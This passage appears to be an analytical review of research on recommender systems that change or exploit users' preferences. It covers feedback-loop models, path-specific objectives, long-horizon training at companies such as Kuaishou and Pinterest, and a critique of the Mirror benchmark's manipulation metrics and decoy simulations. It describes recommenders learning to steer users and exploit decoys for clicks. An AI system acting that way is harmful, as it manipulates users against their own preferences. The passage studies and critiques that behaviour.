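Her interest changes by δ(a) if she clicks the item and by −δ(a) if she sees it but does not click. The value of δ(a) varies by item.

A user whose interest is 1 clicks 73% of the time, so with δ = 0.01, each showing raises her interest by 0.0046 on average. If her interest is −1, she clicks 27% of the time, and each showing lowers it by the same average amount. Repeated exposure therefore tends to strengthen both mild likes and mild dislikes.

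Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. Degeneracy is weak if

limsup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞ as t → ∞,

which allows interests to come back between extremes. It is strong if the distance itself tends to infinity, so that they eventually stay away. Apart from a technical condition, weak degeneracy requires only a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. For strong degeneracy, each change must also be limited in size, and once interest is extreme enough, it must on average keep moving outward by at least some fixed amount. Both results assume that the system keeps showing the item forever.

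Whether people meet these conditions is an empirical question. In a simpler version of the model, interest follows

μ_(t+1) = (1 + k) μ_t + b.

If k is positive, interest moves exponentially away from its balance point unless it starts exactly there. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. Someone who tires of poker the more she likes it would have a negative k, and no amount of poker would make her a fanatic.

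Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five items at a time from a collection of 100, over 5,000 steps. One recommender, the Oracle, was an ideal myopic system: it had exact information about her current interests and always showed her five favorites. It drove her interests to extremes faster than two algorithms that estimated her interests from clicks and sometimes showed unfamiliar items. Random recommendations also moved her interests, but much more slowly. The only recommender faster than the Oracle chose items by how quickly her interest in them would grow, and this strategy also maximized long-run engagement.

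This result shows that a recommender can learn a user's preferences and change them at the same time. The Oracle had perfect information about the user at every step, and it changed her preferences a great deal because it kept acting on that information.

Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that no item keeps coming back indefinitely, but neither is guaranteed to work. A little randomness sped up the Oracle's effect, because the system happened to recommend items that the user became attached to more quickly, while more randomness slowed it down. New items stopped the runaway interests under some of the learning algorithms, but the Oracle produced extremes no matter how quickly the collection grew.

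Myopic training therefore removes one reason for a system to change its users. It cannot prevent changes that follow from giving people more of what they already like, or stop a system from arranging a list to get an immediate click. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders in simulation to see how much the horizon matters.

### Removing the reward for changing the user

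*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers an alternative that keeps the long horizon. Designers first identify a part of the world as "delicate", meaning that a good outcome for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. For a recommender, this could be users' preferences. Training then ignores any reward the system would gain by changing that part.

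To do this, the designers choose a default action and estimate how the user's preferences would develop under it. They score every other action as if her preferences had followed that default course:

score(a) = expected total reward if the system takes action *a* but preferences follow Z_default.

Suppose Ines's chance of clicking a poker video would stay at 10% under the default. Training would then score the poker plan at 10 clicks instead of 50, and cooking would score higher, at 30. Designers can estimate the default by simulating a policy they trust, writing down a rule for how preferences usually develop, or assuming that preferences stay as they are.

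The method does not reward a system for keeping people as they are. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path would earn 10 points, but someone is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, while an agent trained with the new method takes a longer path that earns 1 point. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent trained with the new method takes the short path. A recommender trained this way could follow Ines's interest in poker if she picked it up from friends.

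In the news simulation built by Krueger and colleagues, all three ways of estimating the default reduced the change in users' preferences. Accuracy remained similar, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, as they did under random recommendations, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its accidental effects are harmless. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a user finds radicalizing content the most interesting, so a system could radicalize her just by recommending what she likes.

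The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Beyond a single step, no experiment can isolate the effect that bypasses a user's preferences, so developers need a model of how she would have developed and must rely on its assumptions. They also have to measure her preferences at least partly and make a moral decision about which parts of her state of mind are delicate. If they protect her political views but not her taste in entertainment, the system still has an incentive to change her taste.

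### Long-horizon training in deployed systems

How much these incentives matter today depends partly on how far ahead real systems optimize. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that companies still commonly train systems to predict brief engagement and show whatever scores highest. But YouTube was using reinforcement learning by 2019. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as the cleanest public case, although the algorithm only helped choose which videos would be ranked. YouTube judged the algorithm by how much time users spent watching.

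Two papers from 2025 describe further live tests. *RecoMind* compared reinforcement learning with a myopic policy among 40 million users of a video platform. With reinforcement learning, users watched 8.85% more videos, and views of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. The system optimized within a single session. *xMTF* used reinforcement learning to combine predictions of likes, comments, long views and other responses into one score, with daily watch time as its long-term measure.

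Kuaishou, the company behind OneRec, has tried training a recommender over a longer horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports on a system trained on the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a late 2024 test on 20% of the users of Kuaishou's short-video feed, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, gains described in the paper as highly significant at Kuaishou's scale.

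Reinforcement learning does not always involve a long horizon, however. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems such as OneRec use it to match another model's scores, without optimizing long-term reward. Matveev and colleagues trained their own music recommender to maximize reward over a whole listening session, but evaluated it only on stored data. They used a discount factor of 0.9, the value at which the poker plan was no longer worthwhile.

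Other companies have added long-term signals to ordinary training. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026), a ranking system built on a language model, gives more weight to responses associated with long-term satisfaction in past data. The paper describes this as easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning. Pinterest's *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) similarly trained a model to predict whether people would return to items they had saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on those return visits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%.

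Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a broader system that Pinterest now uses in its home feed, related items, search and notifications. One of its rewards credits a recommendation with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session:

R = r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + …,

where r_i is the value of the user's action *i* steps later and γ is the discount factor. If showing someone an item changes her taste and she then saves more items, the original recommendation gets credit for those saves. Avoiding full reinforcement learning therefore does not remove the incentive to change users, although a reward that stops at the end of the session limits it.

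Pinterest chose its rewards by looking for behavior that came before a lasting increase in use. Wang and colleagues studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and tried to predict which of them would be active on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% of them were. Exploring related items in depth and saving items were among the best predictors. These are correlations, and people who come back more often may have found a service that suits them.

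The designers of an earlier system, described in *Impatient Bandits*, were more explicit about shaping behavior. They assumed that recommendations help listeners over the long term by fostering habits with particular items, and they trained a model to predict how strong those habits would become. Several parts of the app were already using the system when the paper came out.

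## How can manipulation be scored against what a user wanted at the start?

Zhu and colleagues' Mirror benchmark compares what simulated users click with what they would have clicked before any contact with the recommender. They first posted the paper in 2022 and published it in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* in February 2024.

Mirror depends on an action model, the function that gives a simulated user's chance of clicking any item in any list:

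P(click on d) = M(u, d, D),

where u describes the user at that moment, d is the item and D is the whole list. A researcher can write this function by hand or train it on records of real behavior. The recommender under test receives only clicks, which the program draws at random from these probabilities. The researchers use the probabilities themselves to calculate the scores.

A test has four stages:

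1. The researchers run the action model on every item by itself to get each user's initial preferences.
2. They collect training data by having simple strategies recommend items to the users.
3. They train the recommender on those data, and it then recommends items to the same users.
4. They compare the users' responses with their initial preferences.

### Scoring every item alone

The initial preference for an item is

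φ(d) = M(u_0, d, {d}),

where u_0 is the user before any recommendations and {d} is a list containing only that item.

The meaning of this number depends on the action model. In one of the benchmark's simulations, users choose between ways to travel that differ in time and price. They are less likely to choose an option if others in the list are faster or cheaper. An option shown alone has no rivals, so this rule would give every option the same initial preference. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a separate rule for single options, under which users prefer a low sum of time and price. This is reasonable, but it means that the researchers decided what these users wanted at the start rather than deriving it from the rule for lists.

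Another simulation uses a neural network trained on records of web searches. The network processes a list from top to bottom, so the chance of a click on an item depends on the items above it but not those below. Because nothing is above the first item, an item shown alone has the same chance of a click as it would at the top of a full page. "Initial preference" here therefore means the chance of a click on an item when it is listed first.

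### Mixing the training data

If an old system arranged lists to sway people, a new one trained on its log may learn to do the same. To study this, researchers need training data with different amounts of manipulation, but designing a separate strategy for each amount is hard. Zhu and colleagues instead designed two extreme strategies and mixed the data from both.

One strategy orders items by the user's initial preferences, and the other orders them to maximize clicks regardless of those preferences. In the web-search simulation, each list has five items, so the click-maximizing strategy can check all 120 possible orders and choose the one with the most expected clicks. The mix ratio is the fraction of the data that comes from this strategy. Each user contributes ten lists, so at a ratio of 0.3 the click-maximizing strategy arranged three of them and the other arranged seven.

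Another simulation, based on records from online games, has too many possible lists to check one by one, so the click-maximizing strategy is a program trained by reinforcement learning on the simulated users.

Mixing lets researchers change the training data gradually while keeping the users and the algorithm fixed. But no mix ratio corresponds to a real company's log. In the web-search simulation, the click-maximizing strategy has direct access to the action model, so it can predict exactly how each user would respond to every ordering. No real recommender has that information, and a real log probably contains weaker and messier arrangements.

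### The share of clicks on favorites

A user's favorite set, F, contains the K items with the highest initial preferences. Zhu and colleagues use it to define the favorite click-through ratio (FCTR), the share of a user's clicks that go to favorites. For a list D of N items,

CTR = [M(u, d_1, D) + … + M(u, d_N, D)] / N,

FCTR = (sum of M(u, d_i, D) over the favorites in the list) / (sum of M(u, d_i, D) over the whole list).

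In one example, three items have click probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and only the second is a favorite. The CTR is 1.8 / 3 = 0.6, and the FCTR is 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5. FCTR also differs between the two invented video services that reported the same gain in clicks. If every video on the user's preferred subject counts as a favorite, FCTR under the new systems was 0.83 at service A and 0.17 at service B.

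The paper presents a second formula for FCTR as equal to the first. The second formula takes the share of actual clicks that go to favorites in each list, then averages that share over many lists. The two formulas generally give different values. If clicks on the three items above are independent, the average share among lists with at least one click is about 0.57, compared with 0.50 from the first formula. A researcher who works from recorded clicks therefore needs to say which formula she used.

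FCTR also depends heavily on K. If K is large enough to include every item, FCTR is always 1. Suppose K is 3 and Ines would click her third-favorite video 30% of the time and her fourth-favorite 29% of the time. A click on her third-favorite counts toward FCTR and a click on her fourth-favorite does not, though she likes them almost equally. In the travel simulation, Zhu and colleagues count only the best option as a favorite. They do not give K for the web-search simulation.

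### ManiScore

A low FCTR could simply mean that the list contained few favorites. To allow for this, Mirror compares each list with an unbiased ranking, which contains the same items in order of initial preference. Let C_D and F_D be the CTR and FCTR of the tested list, and C_U and F_U those of the unbiased ranking. Then

ManiScore = exp( max{(F_U − F_D) / (F_U + F_D), 0} + max{(C_D − C_U) / (C_D + C_U), 0} ).

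The first term is positive if favorites make up a smaller share of clicks on the tested list than on the unbiased ranking, and the second is positive if the tested list gets more clicks. If ties allow several unbiased rankings, F_U is the lowest FCTR among them and C_U is the highest CTR, which favors the tested list by making both terms as small as the ties allow.

Suppose the unbiased ranking has a CTR of 0.20 and an FCTR of 0.80, while the tested list has a CTR of 0.25 and an FCTR of 0.60. The first term is 0.20 / 1.40 = 0.143, and the second is 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.111. ManiScore is exp(0.143 + 0.111), or about 1.29.

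The lowest possible score is 1 and the formula's upper limit is e², or about 7.39, but scores in practice are much lower than that limit. Even the strategy that checked all 120 orders to find the one with the most clicks averaged 1.38, so a difference of a few hundredths can matter.

ManiScore rises when FCTR falls and when CTR rises, according to Zhu and colleagues' formula and their explanation of its two terms. In one sentence of the paper, they reverse the signs and write that ManiScore is positively correlated with FCTR and negatively with CTR.

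The formula adds the two terms, so a list can score above 1 on either term alone. The invented lists below all have the same unbiased ranking as before.

| Tested list | CTR | FCTR | ManiScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| More clicks, smaller share on favorites | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.29 |
| Fewer clicks, smaller share on favorites | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| More clicks, same share on favorites | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
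| More clicks, larger share on favorites | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.12 |

The list with fewer clicks does not fit Zhu and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires the platform to gain. A recommender could produce such a list just by ranking badly. The last list is a bigger problem because it gets more clicks and directs a larger share of them to the user's favorites, perhaps by putting a favorite next to a worse alternative. Whether that is manipulation is debatable, but it is odd to give it the same score as a list that leaves the share of clicks on favorites unchanged.

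A score that rose above 1 only when both terms were positive would fit the definition better. As it stands, a ManiScore is hard to interpret without the underlying CTR and FCTR.

Averaging ManiScores across lists creates another problem, because the formula replaces negative terms with zero. Suppose that two lists have the same CTR as their unbiased rankings, which both have an FCTR of 0.80. If one tested list has an FCTR of 0.60 and the other has 1.00, the average FCTR is still 0.80, but the ManiScores are 1.15 and 1, which average 1.08. Random variation between lists can therefore raise the average ManiScore.

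Zhu and colleagues report average ManiScores, apparently calculated by scoring each list and then averaging the results. For the click-maximizing strategy, they report 1.38, whereas calculating the score from the average CTR and FCTR would give about 1.34.

ManiScore also measures only the effect of order. The unbiased ranking contains the same items as the tested list, so the comparison does not show whether the recommender left out items the user would have preferred. If a video service removed every cooking video from Ines's lists, ManiScore could stay at 1.

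Finally, the written definition of an unbiased ranking differs from the one used in the experiments. In the experiments, the preference-following strategy orders items by initial preference, meaning the chance of a click on each item on its own. The written definition requires only that the chance of a click on each item within the list never rises from top to bottom.

A manipulative list can meet that requirement. In the 2022 version of the paper, one travel list starts with an option that is not the user's favorite, then shows a worse version of it to make it look good, and puts the favorite last. The click probabilities are 0.39, 0.21 and 0.19, so the list counts as unbiased under the written definition and has a ManiScore of exactly 1. Compared with the same options in order of initial preference, its ManiScore is about 1.44. Zhu and colleagues clearly intend the comparison with initial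 preference, and anyone who reuses the score should do the same.

### The PS score

ManiScore applies to a single list. To measure change over many rounds, the researchers run the action model on each item by itself again, after the user has interacted with the recommender. They rank her K favorites before the first round and after round r, and call these rankings L_0 and L_r. The PS score, for preference shift, is

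PS_r = 1 − RBO(L_0, L_r),

where RBO is rank-biased overlap. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced this measure for comparing rankings that may be incomplete or share only some items, such as the results of two search engines.

To calculate it, take the first d items of each ranking and find the proportion they have in common, A_d. Do this at every depth, then take a weighted sum:

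RBO = (1 − p) · (A_1 + p · A_2 + p² · A_3 + …).

The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. A small p puts most of the weight on the top of the ranking. Identical rankings have an RBO of 1 and a PS score of 0, while rankings with nothing in common have an RBO of 0 and a PS score of 1.

Suppose Ines's favorites at the start are a cooking video, a poker video and an opera video, in that order. Two months later, she ranks poker above cooking. With p = 0.9, the calculation is as follows.

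| Depth | Favorites at the start | Favorites later | Proportion in common | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooking | poker | 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | cooking, poker | poker, cooking | 1 | 0.090 |
| 3 | cooking, poker, opera | poker, cooking, opera | 1 | 0.081 |
| Beyond 3 | unknown | unknown | 1 (assumed) | 0.729 |

RBO is 0.090 + 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.9, so the PS score is 0.1. With p = 0.5, the same swap gives a PS score of 0.5. A PS score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing p.

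The last row of the table matters because the formula is an infinite sum and Ines's rankings have only three items. If a researcher stops after the third item and makes no correction, RBO is 0.171 and the PS score is 0.829. Even if her favorites had not changed at all, the sum would be only 0.100 + 0.090 + 0.081 = 0.271, giving a PS score of 0.729. In general, cutting the sum at K items gives two identical lists an RBO of

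(1 − p) · (1 + p + … + p^(K−1)) = 1 − p^K,

so their PS score is p^K instead of 0. With p = 0.9 and ten items, a user whose preferences had stayed exactly the same would score about 0.35.

The usual correction assumes that the proportion in common at the last known depth continues indefinitely, as in the table. This adds p^K · A_K to the sum. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) reports that researchers typically use this extrapolated version. Webber and colleagues also derived upper and lower bounds, which show how much the unseen items could change the result.

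Zhu and colleagues define PS as an infinite sum, but apply it to rankings of K items. Their definitions and their accounts of the four experiments don't give the K used for this score, the value of p, or a way of handling the items beyond K. In one experiment, the lowest PS score is 0.0024, so cutting the sum short can't have caused a large error there. But in the experiment with game data, the lowest is about 0.65, and without the missing details we can't tell how much of that reflects a change in preferences.

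Some plots show the game results after subtracting the score of the preference-following strategy. This would remove an error that was the same for every algorithm, but the error from an uncorrected sum is p^K · A_K, which varies with how many favorites the two rankings still share. Comparisons between algorithms are more reliable than the absolute scores, but they may still be distorted.

Ties between items can also affect the score. One of the simulations has ten topics with ten items each, and the user's preferences are for topics. If her response depends only on the topic, all ten items on a topic tie, and the researcher has to put them in some order. Using the same arbitrary order before and after makes the two rankings look more alike, while a random order adds noise.

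Corsi and Urbano compared these two ways of breaking ties on search results and artificial rankings. The choice made a difference at two decimal places in 10% of comparisons between search results and 66% of those between artificial rankings. Corsi and Urbano also developed versions of RBO that account for ties directly. Zhu and colleagues do not explain how they handled ties.

The PS score also depends only on the order of a user's preferences. If Ines's chance of clicking the poker video rises from 10% to 29% while cooking stays at 30%, poker still ranks below cooking and her PS score can be 0. If poker then rises to 31%, the score jumps, though her tastes have barely changed since the last measurement. A researcher would have to compare the click probabilities themselves to measure how strongly preferences changed.

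The PS score measures any change in a user's ranking, including one that would have happened without the recommender, and it does not depend on whether the platform gained anything. A high score is therefore not enough to show manipulation, even under Zhu and colleagues' broad definition.

### Who can run the benchmark

To run these tests, a researcher needs the full set of items, the raw output of the ranking model and a model of how users respond. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that individual users do not have access to the first two. They hope to develop an approximate method that people could use to monitor the recommenders they rely on.

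A company that runs a recommender is in the best position to use the benchmark because it has the catalog and the ranking model and can train an action model on its logs. The amount of computation could still be an obstacle. In the web-search simulation, scoring ten candidates for each of 35,000 simulated users takes 350,000 calculations. A platform with ten million items and a million users would need ten trillion, so in practice it would have to use samples.

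Academics can run the benchmark on published algorithms and public data, as Zhu and colleagues did, but the results describe those algorithms in a simulation, not the systems people use. Publishing a platform's code only partly solves this problem. Without X's real ranking weights, for example, outsiders could not have reproduced its lists even with an excellent model of its users.

Some other measures require less access. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* used data on Amazon's books to calculate Barrier-to-Exit, a measure of how hard it is for people to change their preferences. Bogdana Rakova and Rumman Chowdhury had demonstrated the measure in 2019 on MovieLens, a noncommercial movie recommender run by the University of Minnesota. Amazon has a stronger commercial motive to influence people. But this kind of data doesn't show what each reader would have chosen before using the recommender,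 so it can't replace Mirror's first stage.

*SimUSER* (2025) describes another way to measure preferences before and after exposure, using language models as simulated users. In one experiment, a recommender showed 50 of these users only action and horror movies. After 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations, the researchers asked them to rate 500 randomly chosen movies. Ratings tended to rise for the kinds of movie the users had seen most, particularly after more than 20 pages, and to fall for very different kinds.

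Rating a random sample avoids scoring a whole catalog, and numerical ratings, unlike the PS score, show how much a preference changed. But the experiment measures the effect of a deliberately narrow selection of movies, not of a recommender trained to get clicks, and *SimUSER* notes that the result needs checking on other datasets.

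## Does a list that earns more clicks show better knowledge of the user?

Suppose a shopper can't decide between a 500 ml bottle of water for $1.19 and a bottle of cola. Then she notices a 250 ml bottle of water for $1.09. The large bottle now looks like a bargain, since twice the water costs only ten cents more, and she buys it. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses an example like this to explain the decoy effect, in which an option that is clearly worse than one of its rivals makes people more likely to choose that rival.

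They looked for the effect in logs from three studies of people using search engines, covering 841 sessions and 2,685 queries. They counted a result as having a decoy if the page also contained a similar but much less relevant result. They compared 792 such results with similar results that appeared without a decoy. People were more likely to click a result that had a decoy, and they rated it as more useful. The effect on clicks was stronger when the search task was easy. People who knew little about the topic gave especially high ratings. The decoys weren't placed at random, so other features of those pages may explain part of the difference.

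Zhu and colleagues used two simulations to test whether a system trained to get clicks learns to exploit such effects. They programmed the simulated users in one to show a decoy effect, and trained those in the other on web search records.

### How a decoy reverses a choice

In the first simulation, users choose between ways to travel that differ in time and price. Zhu and colleagues give four example options, which we call a bus (d1), a worse bus (d2), a taxi (d3) and a train (d4). The table shows the chance that a user clicks each option, first alone, then with only the bus and the taxi in the list, and then with the worse bus added. We calculated the percentages from their formulas, assuming that the user looks at every option in the list.

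| Option | Time | Price | Alone | Bus and taxi | Worse bus added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus (d1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50.0% | 35.1% | 33.0% |
| Worse bus (d2) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 40.1% | – | 18.1% |
| Taxi (d3) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 52.5% | 38.8% | 24.4% |
| Train (d4) | 0.45 | 0.5 | 51.2% | – | – |
| Any click | | | | 74.0% | 75.6% |

The taxi is the favorite when each option appears alone, and it beats the bus when the two appear together. Adding the worse bus puts the ordinary bus ahead of the taxi and slightly raises the chance that the user clicks something.

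The reversal happens because users in this model try to avoid regret. They regret an option to the extent that the others in the list are faster or cheaper. For option *i*, with time t_i and price m_i,

R_i = Σ_(j≠i) [ max(t_i − t_j, 0) + max(m_i − m_j, 0) ],

P(click on i) = e^(−R_i) / (e^(−1) + Σ_j e^(−R_j)),

where the e^(−1) in the denominator allows for the user clicking nothing.

With only the bus and the taxi in the list, the taxi's regret is 0.6, because it costs 0.6 more than the bus. The bus's regret is 0.7, because it is 0.7 slower. The worse bus is slower and more expensive than the ordinary bus, so it adds nothing to the ordinary bus's regret. But it is 0.4 cheaper than the taxi, which raises the taxi's regret to 1.0. In a simpler model, where each option's appeal depended only on its own time and price, the worse bus would take the same proportion of clicks from the ordinary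 bus and the taxi, so the taxi would still get more clicks than the ordinary bus.

The model reproduces only part of the decoy effect. With the decoy, the bus becomes more likely to be clicked than the taxi, but its chance of a click falls from 35.1% to 33.0%. As Zhu and colleagues describe the effect, the decoy should make people more likely to choose the bus.

### What the decoy adds to a change of order

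Users in the full simulation always look at the first of the list's three places, but they look at the second only 80% of the time and the third 60% of the time. The printed formula for this step omits the chance that a user skips a place, and taken literally it can give the bus a 126% chance of a click. We also calculated the following figures ourselves, including that chance and assuming that users decide independently whether to look at each place. The favorite click-through ratio (FCTR) counts only clicks on the taxi as clicks on a favorite.

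| Order of the list | CTR | FCTR |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, bus, worse bus | 24.4% | 0.46 |
| Bus, worse bus, taxi | 25.1% | 0.22 |
| Taxi, train, bus | 25.3% | 0.45 |
| Bus, train, taxi | 25.2% | 0.22 |

Moving the taxi from first place to last cuts FCTR by about half whether or not the list contains a decoy. The drop is just as large in lists that contain the train, which is not a decoy for either the bus or the taxi. Most of the drop therefore comes from putting the favorite in last place, where 40% of users never look.

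This move earns more clicks because of the decoy. A user who looks only at the first two places has a 74% chance of clicking something if she sees the taxi and the bus, and an 82% chance if she sees the two buses. Choosing between the buses involves no trade-off, because one is both faster and cheaper. Training a system to get clicks therefore rewards putting the two buses first, but not moving the taxi below the train.

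Users in this simulation also lose very little when they choose the bus. To create more variety, Zhu and colleagues generated 100 groups of four options with random times and prices. By our calculation, the favorite leads the bus by at most five percentage points when each appears alone. Most of the other clicks go to options that users like almost as much, so an FCTR of 0.22 is a less serious failure to give users what they want than it sounds.

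### Training two rankers on the travel lists

Zhu and colleagues trained two algorithms, the point-wise ranker DeepFM and the re-ranker SetRank, on clicks from these lists. The training data came from two strategies for ordering the lists. When a list contained a decoy, one strategy put the decoy pair at the top and the other put the favorite first. Both strategies put lists without a decoy in one of two orders, chosen at random.

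As the share of decoy-first data grew, both algorithms earned more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks went to favorites. DeepFM changed gradually, while SetRank changed abruptly somewhere between 40% and 80% decoy-first data. When all the data came from the decoy-first strategy, SetRank had a higher CTR and a lower FCTR than DeepFM.

This difference fits what each algorithm can represent. DeepFM can learn to score buses higher in general, but it gives a bus the same score whether or not a worse bus is in the list. SetRank can learn to put the bus first only when the list includes a worse bus. That may also be why SetRank changed so suddenly, since the order that best predicted clicks on decoy lists would have switched once enough of the data favored the buses.

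The experiment shows that a re-ranker can learn a decoy effect from clicks alone. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers put a decoy in many of the lists and gave every user the same preferences.

### A test with users learned from search records

For the web-search simulation, Zhu and colleagues used 35,000 queries from TianGong-ST, a dataset of real search sessions, and treated each query as one user. A neural network supplies the clicks. Its developers taught it to imitate people by training it against a second network, which was trained to distinguish its clicks from human ones. How well such a network imitates real people is a separate problem.

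In each round, the program drew five of the user's ten candidate documents at random, and the algorithm being tested ranked them. The algorithms did not choose the documents, so any difference in CTR came from the order alone.

The researchers tested DeepFM, SetRank and a third algorithm, LambdaFM. LambdaFM scores each document separately, as DeepFM does, but it is trained mainly to put pairs of documents in the right order, with more weight on the pairs that matter most to the ranking. For the results below, the training data came half from the preference-following strategy and half from the click-maximizing one. The table also includes those two strategies. We calculated the last two columns ourselves, treating FCTR as the share of all clicks that went to favorites.

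| Method | CTR | FCTR | ManiScore | Favorite clicks per 1,000 items | Other clicks per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-following strategy | 0.1961 | 0.8383 | 1 | 164.4 | 31.7 |
| DeepFM | 0.2010 | 0.7467 | 1.1217 | 150.1 | 50.9 |
| LambdaFM | 0.2012 | 0.7188 | 1.1537 | 144.6 | 56.6 |
| SetRank | 0.2031 | 0.7293 | 1.1382 | 148.1 | 55.0 |
| Click-maximizing strategy | 0.2323 | 0.5500 | 1.3838 | 127.8 | 104.5 |

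Zhu and colleagues conclude that a higher click-through rate does not necessarily mean a better understanding of what users initially preferred. For the simulated users, comparing the two fixed strategies is enough to show this. The click-maximizing strategy earned 18% more clicks than the preference-following one, but 22% fewer clicks on favorites. Someone who compared them by click-through rate alone would choose the strategy that served initial preferences worse.

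FCTR does not directly measure understanding either. The click-maximizing strategy could have worked out every initial preference exactly and still had a low FCTR, because a system can know what a user wants and arrange the list for some other purpose.

### How much the trained algorithms differ

The evidence from the three trained algorithms is weaker. SetRank's CTR is only about 1% higher than DeepFM's. For every 1,000 items shown, it earned 2.1 more clicks in total but 2.0 fewer on favorites, so its whole gain came from non-favorites. This fits the idea that the re-ranker gets extra clicks by influencing users. But the differences are small, and Zhu and colleagues report one figure for each algorithm without a margin of error, so we can't tell whether retraining the algorithms would produce the same order.

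SetRank, however, earned more clicks than LambdaFM, both in total and on favorites, so the algorithm with the higher CTR served initial preferences better in this comparison. The point-wise LambdaFM had the highest ManiScore of the three algorithms. Because it scores each document separately, it cannot account for one document making another look good, so its low FCTR must have some other cause.

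DeepFM and LambdaFM differ only in how they were trained. Their CTRs are almost identical, but their FCTRs differ by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points between DeepFM and SetRank. In this test, the training objective affected FCTR more than the ability to consider neighboring documents did.

LambdaFM has lower CTR and lower FCTR than SetRank, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that going against users' preferences does not always amount to effective manipulation. That is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a score that ranks LambdaFM as the more manipulative of the two because its larger loss of FCTR outweighs its smaller gain in clicks.

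Averaging list by list also raises these ManiScores. If we calculate them from the average CTR and FCTR instead, LambdaFM and SetRank nearly tie at about 1.094 and 1.091, and DeepFM gets about 1.073. Variation between lists therefore accounts for more than a third of the amount by which the trained algorithms' reported scores exceed the minimum of 1.

A more basic problem is that an algorithm can get a low FCTR by ranking badly. The trained algorithms had to estimate preferences from clicks, while the preference-following strategy was given them exactly, so the algorithms would have lost some FCTR even if they had learned nothing about how documents affect one another. Their higher CTR may not show influence either, because a random order might also earn more clicks than the preference-following order. Zhu and colleagues do not report a result for random lists, which would have shown how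 high ManiScore can go without learned influence.

A developer would not have learned any of this from the offline measures. SetRank scored highest of the three on AUC (0.7054) and NDCG (0.5835), which measure how well a model's ranking agrees with recorded clicks. DeepFM scored lowest on both but had the highest FCTR. The click-maximizing strategy had a lower NDCG (0.5476) than any of the trained algorithms but earned by far the most clicks once users responded to its own lists.

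More accurate ranking doesn't necessarily make people more vulnerable to decoys. In their work on the decoy effect in search, Chen and colleagues also compared text-retrieval models on 97 topics. They measured each model's vulnerability by combining the number of decoy pairs in its results with the quality of those results. TCT-ColBERT and SPLADE++ were more accurate and less vulnerable, particularly when only the top few results counted. Accuracy was judged by relevance to the query. Favoring decoys doesn't directly improve a model's results by that standard, but a model that learns from clicks may learn to favor them.

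### Why a worse first result can bring more clicks

Zhu and colleagues also looked at how the click-maximizing strategy gets its extra clicks. For each simulated user, they took the document with the highest initial preference and one with a medium preference. When the favorite came first, users rated the other document lower. When the medium document came first, users gave both documents higher scores, and the total for the pair was greater. The researchers compare this to the decoy effect, because seeing a less favored document first changes how users judge the favorite.

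The resemblance is loose, because the worse bus helped the ordinary bus overtake the taxi, whereas here the favorite can gain as well. Suppose a user has a 50% chance of clicking her favorite when it comes first and a 20% chance of clicking the medium document after it, and that reversing the order changes these chances to 55% and 40%. She is now more likely to click her favorite, yet FCTR falls from 0.71 to 0.58 because the other document gained more. A fall in FCTR therefore does not always mean that favorites lost clicks. This can't be what usually happened in the simulation, though, since the click-maximizing strategy reduced the total number of clicks on favorites.

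Searchers' ordinary behavior could also produce this pattern. Someone who finds the answer in the first result has no reason to click another. If the first result is only fairly good, she may click it, find that it doesn't answer her question and try the next one. A network trained on search records could learn this habit, and a strategy that maximizes clicks would then delay the best answer. She would click more because the list served her badly, even though nothing had distorted her judgment. Zhu and colleagues do not test this explanation. It would apply less well to a video feed, where people often want to watch another video after one they enjoyed.

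The researchers then trained DeepFM and SetRank only on lists from the click-maximizing strategy and recorded where each algorithm put the documents the user liked most and least.

| Algorithm | Average place of the favorite | Average place of the least favorite |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFM | 2.56 | 3.47 |
| SetRank | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The researchers conclude that SetRank manipulates users more because it places their favorites lower. But a random order of five documents would put every document at an average place of 3. SetRank may have learned to mix good and bad documents in a way that attracts clicks, or its order may have had little to do with preferences. The average places under the click-maximizing strategy would help distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers do not report them.

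### The effect of the training data

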